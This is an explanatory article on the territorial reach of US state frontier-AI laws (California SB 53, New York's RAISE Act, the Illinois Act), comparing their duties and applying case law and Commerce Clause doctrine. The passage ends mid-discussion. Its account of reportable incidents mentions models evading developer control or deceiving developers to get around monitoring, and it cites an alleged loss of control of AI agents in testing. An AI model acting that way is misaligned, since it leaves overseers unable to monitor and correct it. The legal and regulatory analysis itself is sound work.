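# How far US state frontier AI laws reach developers in other states and abroad

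## What do the state frontier AI laws require, and what decides whether they reach an outsider?

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, not the people and businesses that use them. Congress has passed no such law, but three states have. California was first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that replaced its text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with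 the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (the Illinois Act). Similar bills were pending in Michigan and Massachusetts in June 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

A developer can train a model in Texas or China and have users in Chicago the day the model goes online. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, he seems to have hoped that other governments would copy it. *California's SB 53*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, quotes his signing statement on shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". Whether California can legally make a developer elsewhere obey the law is a harder question.

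All three laws are milder than earlier proposals. Newsom vetoed a much stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and its successor, SB 53, was weakened before it passed. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes that include dropping a requirement for independent audits and reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In New York, the 2025 version of RAISE forbade large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment removed that ban, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). None of the three laws now forbids a company to release a model because the model is too dangerous. They mostly require disclosure, and they hold the company to what it has disclosed.

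### Whom the laws cover

Under these laws, a *frontier model* is a model trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks, whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to.

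The other threshold is revenue. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner, so a small laboratory in a high-revenue group counts as large. The definitions are worded almost identically in the enacted California text (reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. None of the definitions depends on where the company has its headquarters. Each law's required link to the state comes from other wording or from rules of interpretation.

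Some published summaries of the New York law are wrong about computing costs. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say New York requires more than $100 million in computing costs, but the March amendment removed that test.

SB 53 and RAISE impose duties only on developers. CSIS points out that they leave out companies that rent out computing power, which SB 1047 would have covered. Businesses that merely use a frontier model have no duties either, though Cooley advises companies that retrain or heavily modify one to check whether they have become developers.

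### What a developer has to do

Most of the duties concern *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias, privacy violations or job losses, however widespread.

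A large frontier developer must write and publish a safety framework describing how it deals with these risks. The laws list ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which the company treats a capability as dangerous, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), its use of outside evaluators and the risks from models it uses only internally. They do not prescribe what the thresholds or protections should be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a very light-touch approach. But the developer must also comply with its own framework, and failure to do so is a violation that carries a penalty, so a company that commits to less in its framework has fewer commitments it can be penalized for breaking. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version,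 with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day it deploys the model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, and give a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played. Developers that already publish this information in a system card or model card, the technical document that usually accompanies a release, do not need to write it up again.

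Developers must report four kinds of *critical safety incident* to the state: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury; loss of control of a frontier model that results in death or bodily injury; and a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The requirement of death or injury in the second and third categories excludes many incidents. In a complaint filed in November 2026 (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*), the Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, an episode in which nobody died or was hurt would not count as a loss-of-control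 incident, so OpenAI would have to report it only if it fitted another category.

When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The deadlines for other incidents differ by state, as shown in the table below.

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models, every three months unless they have arranged another reasonable schedule. These summaries stay confidential. This duty matters for the laws' reach because it can apply to a model that has not been released to customers anywhere.

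Only Illinois also requires a yearly audit. Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later, the company must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance with the framework and transparency duties. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

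New York and Illinois, unlike California, bar a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, until it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the regulator's costs. This may be the duty that affects outsiders most directly, and it is the only one in these laws that makes access to the state conditional on paperwork. The statement must list the company's name, its offices in the state, its contact people and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years.

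Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations. New York dropped its equivalent protection in the March amendment.

### Dates, enforcers and penalties

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (Illinois Act) |
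|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for ordinary incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Disclosure statement | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
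| Who can sue for civil penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

In Illinois, incident reports go to both the agency and the Attorney General. Private citizens cannot sue for these penalties in any of the three states, although SB 53 allows employees who suffer retaliation to sue.

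These penalties apply only to *large* frontier developers. A company with $300 million in revenue and a frontier model must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the penalty sections do not apply to it if it does neither. The sums are modest for large developers, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of their yearly revenue. The sections do not specify how to count violations, for instance whether a framework that is a hundred days late is one violation or a hundred. New York and Illinois do specify this for a missing disclosure statement, with a separate penalty of $1,000 a day that the agency itself can impose after a hearing.

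New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, and the new state office has opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). States can also use other laws, because the frontier laws leave a developer's obligations under those laws intact. The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53.

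### Four separate questions

Suppose a developer has no office in any of these states and ignores the duties. Whether a state can do anything about it depends on four questions, which are easy to run together:

1. Does the statute cover this developer? That is a matter of reading the law: the two thresholds, plus whatever connection to the state its wording requires.
2. May the state impose the duty? A law can cover a company by its terms and still be invalid under the US Constitution.
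3. Can the state's courts hear a case against the developer? A valid law is of no use in a court that has no power over the defendant.
4. Can the state enforce the judgment? Winning a penalty and collecting it are different things, above all when the money is abroad.

Most of the argument concerns two clauses of the Constitution. One, the Commerce Clause, gives Congress power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. Its text does not restrict the states, but the Supreme Court has inferred from it that a state may not discriminate against commerce from elsewhere or unduly burden it. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. It is disputed how far the rule also stops a state from controlling business wholly outside its borders.

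The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take a person's property without due process, and companies count as persons. A court that orders a company to pay a penalty is taking its property, so the court needs personal jurisdiction, a legitimate basis for power over that company. Courts in a company's home state have it for nearly any claim. Courts in other states usually get it through purposeful availment, which means that the company chose to do business in the state or aimed its activity there. The case must also arise from or relate to that business or activity.

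A company with millions of customers in California will struggle to argue under the Due Process Clause that a California court has no power over it, but it can still argue under the dormant Commerce Clause that the law the court is applying burdens the national market too heavily. Congress can permit a state law that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise block, but it cannot permit a state to deny due process.

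A company in Austin, Texas, with $2 billion in revenue that trains a frontier model there and sells subscriptions in every state would meet both of SB 53's thresholds. Cooley notes that SB 53 has no express territorial limit, but that California courts generally presume state statutes do not reach conduct elsewhere. The company's sales to Californians would help the state answer that objection, and would make it likely that a California court could hear a case about the model. The company might still argue that California has no authority to set terms for a model built in Texas and sold nationwide. If the company lost and kept money in a San Francisco bank, the state could collect there. If it had no assets in California, the state might have to ask a Texas court to help it collect. States must generally honour one another's judgments, but an old exception covers judgments that punish, and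 a civil penalty owed to a state could fall within it.

If the company's revenue were $300 million instead of $2 billion, it would be just as exposed to California's courts, but SB 53's civil penalty would no longer apply to it. If its revenue were still $2 billion but it sold nothing in California, and Californians downloaded the model's weights from a public website where the company had posted them, it would still have deployed the model under SB 53, because making a model available for copying is enough. But it would be arguable whether the company had aimed anything at California. If it had not, a California court might have to dismiss the case without deciding whether the company broke the law.

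## What connection to the state does each law require?

The three laws use nearly the same definitions but differ in the link to the state they require. SB 53 does not specify one. The RAISE Act covers only models that have some link to New York. The Illinois Act requires a link to Illinois for the disclosure statement but does not specify one for its other duties. Where a law does not specify a link, a court has to decide what link is required, and courts in all three states start by presuming that a statute does not govern conduct outside the state.

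### California: no territorial clause

SB 53, in the copy that AGORA reproduces, defines a frontier developer only by whether it has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A company that trained its model in Texas and has never had a customer, an employee or an office in California fits that definition. The sections on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports do not narrow it. The whistleblower section comes closest to a territorial limit, but it only determines where an employee can seek an injunction, which is any county where the violation occurred or where the employer "resides or transacts business".

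Some other California laws have a narrower test than SB 53. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 applies to a company only if it does business in California, handles the personal information of California residents and meets one of several size thresholds. It also exempts the collection or sale of data that takes place wholly outside the state. The climate-disclosure law of 2023, SB 253, applies to companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in revenue. "Doing business" is a vague phrase, and the privacy act does not define it. Still, a company with no customers, staff or property in California can be fairly sure from the wording of these two laws that they do not apply to it, but cannot be as sure from the wording of SB 53.

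The Attorney General could argue that legislators who had used the phrase before omitted it here because they wanted a wider law. A developer could answer that they omitted it because courts would apply the usual presumption anyway. The developer's argument is stronger, because under that presumption a missing territorial clause does not count as a decision to reach other states.

### How a California court would fill the gap

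The presumption is more than a century old in California. In *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916), the state's accident commission had awarded compensation to a man hired in California to work in Alaska, where he was injured. The California Supreme Court annulled the award. It reasoned that the legislature might have had the power to cover the injury, but that a court should not assume it meant to. That intention had to be clearly expressed or reasonably inferable from the act's language, purpose, subject matter or history.

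*Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) applied the rule to a company that acted both inside and outside California. Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona sued Oracle, then based in California, for unpaid overtime. The California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they had worked in California, even though they lived elsewhere. The instructors also sought overtime for their work in other states under California's unfair-competition statute, arguing that Oracle had decided at its California headquarters not to pay them. The court rejected that argument because the unlawful act was failing to pay overtime, not adopting a mistaken pay policy, and the agreed facts did not show that the failure to pay had happened in California.

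Under *Sullivan*, a court identifies the act that the statute makes unlawful and asks where it took place. This test is awkward to apply to SB 53 because most violations are omissions, such as not publishing a report or not sending a summary. The Attorney General would argue that a company that must send a document to the Office of Emergency Services fails to deliver it in California, where the office is. The developer would reply that any legislature could then escape the presumption against extraterritorial application by requiring people to file something in its own capital. That reply has some force, and a court that accepted it would have to look past the filing to the activity that triggers the filing requirement.

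The duties differ in how closely they connect to California. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, and if Californians can use the model, at least part of the deployment happens in California. A false statement about catastrophic risk on a company's website reaches readers in California. The duties to report incidents and to summarize the risks of internal use are harder to tie to the state. A model can deceive its developer's monitoring system in a laboratory in Oregon without involving anyone in California. Compliance with the safety framework also depends mostly on what the company does where it trains and tests its models.

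California's courts have some freedom to choose what connection to the state a law requires. In *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020), the California Supreme Court had to decide which pilots and flight attendants were entitled to the wage statements California law requires, given that they spent most of their working time in the air or in other states. The court asked what connection to California should trigger that provision. It decided that employees must work principally in California or, if they don't work mainly in any one state, have their base of operations there. A court could likewise choose a connection for SB 53 that suits a law about catastrophic risk.

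The state has good support for that argument. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the number of people killed or injured and does not require any of them to be in California. Its findings describe a need to track the frontier of AI research and to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks, and a law that excluded models trained elsewhere would do this badly. Section 5(b) also requires courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes. This does not substitute for a territorial clause, because liberal construction applies to ambiguous words and SB 53 has no words on territorial reach. But section 5(b) could still help the state slightly, because an inference from a law's purpose can overcome the California presumption even without express language.

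A court would probably accept either sales to Californians or substantial work on the model in California as a sufficient link, and refuse to apply SB 53 to a company that had neither. No regulator can settle the question first, because the act lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules recognizing equivalent federal reporting standards but gives it no general power to interpret the rest of the act. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition of a frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

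### New York: a test that follows the model

Section 1425 of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, limits the act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. The clause predates the March 2026 amendment, as Loring (2026) quoted almost the same words from the earlier version in *New York's RAISE Act* in January.

The act defines only one of the three verbs, "deploy", as making a model available to a third party. That probably covers selling subscriptions to people in New York, wherever the servers are, although the definition leaves unclear whether deployment happens where the servers run or where the customer is. "Developed in part" could cover a small team in Manhattan that fine-tunes a model whose main training run took place in Texas. It is less clear whether it covers a contractor in Buffalo who writes test questions for the model. It is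 also unclear where a model is "operating" if an employee in New York uses an internal model that runs on a server in Virginia. The answer could be Virginia, New York or both.

Section 1425 applies the act based on the model's connection to New York, regardless of where the conduct at issue took place. For example, a company in Seattle might sell a model in New York and also use it in an Oregon laboratory to write code. If the model deceives the laboratory's monitoring system in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, the company must report this to New York within 72 hours because it deploys the model there, even though the incident happened entirely in Oregon. For the same reason, its quarterly summaries to New York must cover any assessments of the risks of using that model in Oregon. If section 1425 had limited the act to conduct in New York, the company could have argued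 that neither duty applied.

A test that follows the model can also exclude a developer's unreleased models. If the Seattle company is training a successor in Oregon, and nobody in New York has worked on it or used it, the successor is outside the act, even if the company's current model has a million customers in New York. The successor comes within the act once the company releases it to New Yorkers, or perhaps as soon as one of its New York engineers starts working on it. Risks from unreleased models are a particular focus of the laws, so this gap could be significant where a developer has no technical staff in New York.

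Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, summarizes the act as applying to frontier developers who develop, deploy or operate one or more frontier models in New York. This summary is wider than section 1425 in one respect, since one model in New York would bring in the company and, it seems, all its other frontier models. But it is also narrower, since the company itself would have to do one of these things in New York, while section 1425 does not specify who has to deploy or operate the model. If a bank runs a developer's model on its own machines in Manhattan, the model is operating in New York, whatever the developer intended. The same reasoning could apply to weights that a New Yorker downloads.

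The difference between the two tests won't affect most developers, because a company that sells a model in New York meets both. It matters for unreleased models and for models that reach New York through someone else. In those cases, the enacted text should prevail over a summary of it.

New York courts also presume that state statutes do not apply outside the state. In *Global Reinsurance v. Equitas* (2012), the New York branch of a German reinsurer complained that Lloyd's syndicates in London had agreed not to compete with one another in handling claims. The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, held that the state's antitrust statute did not reach a conspiracy in London, even if a New York business suffered the loss. On that reasoning, the RAISE Act would not cover a model whose only link to New York is the risk it poses to New Yorkers, and section 1425 leads to the same result.

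*Goshen v. Mutual Life* (2002) concerned a section of New York's General Business Law, which also contains the RAISE Act. A Florida man who had bought life insurance there through a Florida agent claimed that the insurer had devised its misleading sales campaign in New York. The Court of Appeals held that the consumer had to be deceived in New York, and that planning the campaign there was not enough. Under section 1425, by contrast, the RAISE Act applies to an AI model developed in New York even if all its users are elsewhere.

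How much of the presumption survives section 1425 is an open question. The section covers models that are only partly in New York, so the legislature must have expected the act to reach some models that are largely outside the state, which is fairly clear evidence of intent. A developer could still argue that the clause identifies the models but does not affect the separate presumption about conduct, so New York cannot demand a report on an incident in Oregon. This argument is weaker than its California counterpart. The reporting duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of the developer's frontier models, including incidents during internal use, and a court that excluded incidents outside New York would have to add a limit that the legislature did not write.

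Section 1426 also contains a territorial exemption for accredited colleges and universities in New York State, to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. A university in New Jersey that trained a frontier model and made it available in New York would not be exempt. The difference may never matter in practice, because few universities can afford 10^26 operations, but this is a rare case where the act explicitly treats in-state and out-of-state institutions differently.

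Unlike California, New York has given a regulator general power to make rules implementing its act. Under section 1429, the new office in the Department of Financial Services could define when a model is "operating" in the state or what counts as developing it "in part". The office could not extend the act to models with no link to New York, because section 1425 limits the act to models that have one.

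### The disclosure statement as a condition of operating

Under section 1428 of the RAISE Act, a developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs to operate in New York, so the requirement depends on the developer's own conduct. If a bank runs a model on its own machines in Manhattan, the model might fall within section 1425, but the developer could argue that it had not itself operated anything in New York and so did not have to file.

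The legislature clearly expected companies based outside New York to file. The statement must give the company's principal place of business separately from its New York offices, and the section does not require the company to have an office in the state. In its list of owners, a publicly traded company has to name only those who own at least 50% of it, and many companies will have no such owner. The company must renew the statement early if the model changes owners or the information materially changes.

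EconoTimes reported that New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A company that becomes large because its 2026 revenue passed $500 million will gain that status on 1 January 2027. The filing deadline is the same day, probably before the company has finalized its 2026 accounts.

The act requires large developers to pay the office's costs in "pro rata shares" but gives no formula. The office could divide the costs equally, by revenue, or by some measure of use in New York. An out-of-state developer with few New York customers would pay much less under the last method than under the first. Developers that register also have a reason to care whether others do, since each one that doesn't register leaves the rest with more to pay. The office must publish a list of developers that have filed, so the first list will show which developers outside New York accept that the act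 covers them.

The daily penalty for not filing adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to owe it. The company would also owe its unpaid share of the costs. But the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million when a large developer fails to transmit a document the act requires, which appears to include the disclosure statement. New York's Executive Law also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a business from persistently acting illegally in the state. The RAISE Act preserves existing legal remedies, so the Attorney General could try to use that power against a developer that kept selling without filing. An order to stop selling in New York would hurt a large developer far more than the fine.

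### Illinois: New York's wording for one duty only

The Illinois act uses New York's phrase "in whole or in part" only in Section 18, which bans developing, deploying or operating a model without a disclosure statement. The act has no equivalent of New York's section 1425. The framework, transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties in Sections 10 and 15 do not depend on any activity in Illinois.

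The daily penalty in Section 18 does not quite match the ban. It applies to a person who develops, deploys or operates a model "in this State", but omits the ban's words "in whole or in part". A developer with a slight presence in Illinois could therefore argue that it had broken the rule but did not owe the penalty. A court would probably read the two clauses together. New York's penalty clause has the opposite slip, mentioning only models that are "in part" in New York.

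Sections 10 and 15, which contain the audit and reporting duties, omit the territorial limit that the law uses in another section. Courts often infer that such an omission is deliberate, which would leave those duties with no territorial limit. But Illinois courts also apply the presumption against extraterritoriality, so the omission alone would not extend the duties to a company with no link to the state.

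The leading Illinois case is *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), about an insurer's use of cheaper replacement parts in car repairs across the country. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the state's consumer-fraud statute covered a transaction only if its circumstances occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. State Farm had its headquarters in Illinois and had devised the practice there, but the court held that this was not enough. If courts applied that standard to frontier models, a developer in Seattle could reasonably argue that much of the Illinois Act did not reach it. The developer's framework, its testing and most of its users would be outside Illinois, which has about 4% of the US population.

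However, *Avery* involved private claims about individual repairs, and its standard fits an online service less well. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court considered Illinois's biometric data law, which also has no territorial clause. Facebook argued that it had processed the users' face data on servers outside Illinois. The court found it reasonable to infer that the legislature had meant to protect people in Illinois even if some of the relevant activity happened elsewhere. The court was deciding whether the case could proceed as a class action, not who should win, but its reasoning would help the state against a developer that sells to people in Illinois. It would help less with the yearly audit, which examines how the company behaves inside its laboratories.

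### What law firms tell developers

Law firms have given clients different accounts of the connection these laws require. The broadest is in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), which says that the text of the laws covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois. The firm takes this to mean effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

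Crowell & Moring's prediction is probably right for companies that sell to the public, but none of the laws makes access by residents the test. Section 1425 comes closest, because a model that a developer makes available to New Yorkers is very likely deployed in New York. But it also covers a model that the developer builds or uses in New York and offers to nobody. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to have users anywhere, so its text covers more developers than Crowell & Moring describes. If a court applies the presumption, accessibility alone may not be enough, for instance when one Californian gets around a block to use a service that the company does not offer in California.

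Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) takes a narrower view of the Illinois act. It predicts that developers already covered in California or New York will also be covered in Illinois if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly there. This applies the condition in Section 18 to the entire act, although Sections 10 and 15 do not contain it. A court might sensibly reach the same result, but it would have to rely on the presumption. Loring's closing summary of the New York act is narrower still, because it mentions developing and operating models in New York but not deploying them. Read literally, it might suggest that a company that only sells access from outside the state is not covered, although Loring quotes the full clause earlier in the same article.

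None of these short client alerts cites a court decision on territorial scope. Large developers may not force such a decision. Crowell & Moring reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to fit all three states' requirements. A company that has decided to comply everywhere has little reason to litigate over the meaning of "in part". Disputes are more likely to come from companies with only one weak connection to a state.

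### Four companies

Suppose each company in the table below has trained a frontier model and had $2 billion in revenue last year, which makes it a large frontier developer. Suppose also that its only links to the three states are those described. The answers concern only what the statutes cover after a court applies the presumption, and they assume all three laws are in force.

| Company | California | New York | Illinois |
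|---|---|---|---|
| Based in Washington State, sells access in all three states | Very likely covered | Covered | Must file a disclosure statement; very likely owes the other duties |
| Based in Texas, uses its model only internally and only in Texas | Within the definition, but probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Based in Colorado, sells everywhere except New York, where it blocks users | Very likely covered | Probably not covered | Same as the Washington company |
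| Based in Nevada, with a research office in San Francisco but no customers in the three states | Probably covered if the office works on the model | Not covered | Probably not covered |

**The Washington company** has the least room to argue that the laws do not reach it. It deploys its model to customers in each state, so it owes each state a transparency report, though it can give them all the same one. It must also file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, but not in California. (Davis Polk and Latham & Watkins's comparison chart both show no such requirement in California, although Latham & Watkins implies one elsewhere.) The company's best argument concerns incidents in its Seattle laboratory. It could argue that California's SB 53 does not govern what happens in Washington State. That argument would be harder to make against New York's law, which depends on whether the model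 is in New York, not on where the incident occurred.

**The Texas company** could be a drug maker or a trading firm that trained a model for its own staff. It does not have to publish a transparency report, because it has not deployed the model to a third party. Read literally, SB 53 would still require it to publish a safety framework, send California summaries of its internal-use assessments and report incidents. The presumption matters most here, because without it California would be regulating a Texas company's use of its own software in Texas. If the company opened a trading desk in Manhattan and gave the traders access, the model would arguably be operating partly in New York, and the company would have to file a disclosure statement there before the traders logged in.

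Sharing a model outside the company can also count as deploying it. None of the three laws defines "third party", so it is unclear whether giving the model to a subsidiary in Los Angeles counts as deployment. Giving it to an outside firm mainly for evaluation does not. Illinois extends that exception to research, so a Texas company could let a Chicago university study its model without deploying it under the Illinois Act. The same arrangement with a university in New York would fall within New York's exception only if the main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model itself.

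**The Colorado company** has a good argument that New York's act does not reach it, as long as its block works. It has not offered the model to anyone in New York, and it has no staff there who develop or use it. But section 1425 requires neither knowledge nor intent, and some New Yorkers will use a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be somewhere else. A bigger problem arises if a business customer in Chicago builds the model into its own product and sells that product in New York. The model is then arguably operating in New York because of the customer's actions. The Colorado company could forbid this in its contracts, and the state office could make a rule that protects developers who take reasonable steps to stay out of New York, but the act itself contains no such protection.

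Blocking users would help a company less in California, because SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not require users in the state. A company that blocked Californians would still meet the definition and would have to rely on the presumption. It would lose most of the presumption's benefit if its engineers worked in California.

California's claim to regulate **the Nevada company** depends heavily on what the people in its San Francisco office do. If forty researchers there run the reinforcement learning for the company's frontier model, part of the model's development takes place in California, and the state can say it is regulating work done within its borders. If they work on an unrelated robotics project, the link is much weaker. The company could also cite *Sullivan* to argue that a decision taken in a California office does not bring everything that follows from it under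 California law. If the office were in Manhattan, there would be much less to argue about, because a model that those forty people helped to build is "developed in part" in New York.

Of SB 53's provisions, the whistleblower rules would most clearly apply to the San Francisco office. Under *Ward*, an employee's principal place of work is a natural test for whether an employment law applies. A safety researcher there could therefore report the company to the Attorney General and sue if it retaliated, even if a court decided that the company did not have to publish a safety framework for a model it trained in Nevada.

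## Can a state impose duties that change what developers do in other states?

A developer in Seattle could accept that the RAISE Act covers its model and still argue that New York has no constitutional power over what happens in its laboratory. That argument depends on the extraterritoriality doctrine, a contested part of the dormant Commerce Clause that bars a state from controlling commerce that takes place wholly outside it. The doctrine has been much weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected its broadest form in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross. A developer that sells a model in a state is now unlikely to escape disclosure duties about that model by invoking the doctrine. It could still help a company that has no customers in the state or keeps a particular model out of it.

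### Milk, takeovers, liquor and beer

*Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935) concerned a New York law that set a minimum price dealers had to pay farmers for milk. To stop dealers from getting around the minimum, the state also barred them from selling milk they had bought for less in other states. Seelig, a New York dealer, bought its milk in Vermont. The Supreme Court ruled for Seelig because New York had no power to regulate the price paid for milk in Vermont.

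*Edgar v. MITE* (1982) concerned an Illinois law that made anyone bidding for a company's shares register the offer with the state and wait 20 days. The law could apply even if none of the shareholders lived in Illinois. A majority of the justices struck it down because its burden on interstate commerce outweighed its benefits. Four of them, one short of a majority, added that a state may not directly regulate transactions wholly outside its borders.

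In *Brown-Forman Distillers v. New York State Liquor Authority* (1986), the Court struck down a New York law that made distillers affirm every month that they charged no more in New York than in any other state. Once a distiller had posted its New York price for the month, it could not offer a discount in Ohio without breaking New York law. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court struck down a similar Connecticut rule for beer, based on prices in neighboring states, and drew a general test from these cases. The "critical inquiry", it wrote, was whether a law's practical effect was to control conduct beyond the state's borders, and judges should also ask what would happen if many states passed similar laws.

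Taken literally, that test would threaten many ordinary laws. For example, if a state bans a toxic paint ingredient, factories in other states change how they mix paint. Lower courts never applied the test that strictly, but they disagreed about its limits. Badger (2025), in *The Gadfly of the Dormant Commerce Clause*, notes that some Supreme Court justices have called dormant Commerce Clause case law a "quagmire".

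### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) was about Proposition 12, which California voters approved in 2018. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, or from the offspring of those pigs. Californians eat about 13% of the nation's pork, and almost all of it comes from pigs raised in other states. Farmers in states such as Iowa and North Carolina, who had no vote on the measure, would therefore have to do most of the rebuilding needed to comply. Justice Brett Kavanaugh put the cost to producers at hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions.

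The pork producers argued that *Healy* and the earlier cases had created an "almost per se" rule, a nearly automatic ban, against state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere. They did not claim that California was favoring its own farmers. All nine justices rejected the proposed rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained in the Court's opinion that New York and Connecticut had lost the milk, liquor and beer cases because their protectionist laws deliberately took away competitive advantages from out-of-state businesses or consumers. He thought lawyers had read too much into the broad language of those decisions.

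Gorsuch also wrote that the producers' rule would have cast doubt on many state laws, perhaps most, because in a national market they have the practical effect of controlling behavior in other states. Inspection, quarantine and health laws have had that effect since the country's early years.

The justices upheld Proposition 12 by five votes to four, dividing over a separate test, whether it burdened commerce too heavily. But states still may not discriminate against outside businesses, and the price cases remain good law. The Court also did not overrule *Edgar*. In a footnote, it distinguished *Edgar* because the Illinois law had applied directly to deals made in other states by people "with no connection to the State". It added that the real problem with such a law might be the Constitution's division of authority among the states, not the Commerce Clause. According to the Federalist Society's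 account of the case, Justice Kavanaugh suggested other possible sources for a limit, including the clause that makes states give full faith and credit to one another's laws. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, concluded that the dormant Commerce Clause no longer limits a state's territorial reach, but that even Gorsuch seemed to think something in the Constitution must.

The footnote is the most promising part of *Ross* for an AI developer in another state, but it is vague about what counts as a connection. Doing some business in the state might be enough, or the particular transaction or model might need its own link to the state. The answer could decide the case for a company with customers in California and an unreleased model in Oregon.

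### How lower courts have read *Ross*

The broadest reading of what survives comes from a case about generic drugs. Minnesota had barred manufacturers from excessively raising the prices of generic drugs sold to consumers in the state. Manufacturers usually sell to national wholesalers and do not control where the drugs end up. None of the three largest wholesalers is a Minnesota company. Minnesota conceded that it could penalize a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later reached Minnesota. In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General*, Judge Kobes (2025) wrote for a panel of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, that the law was probably unconstitutional. The panel held that challengers need not show discrimination when a state controls the price of sales made wholly outside its borders.

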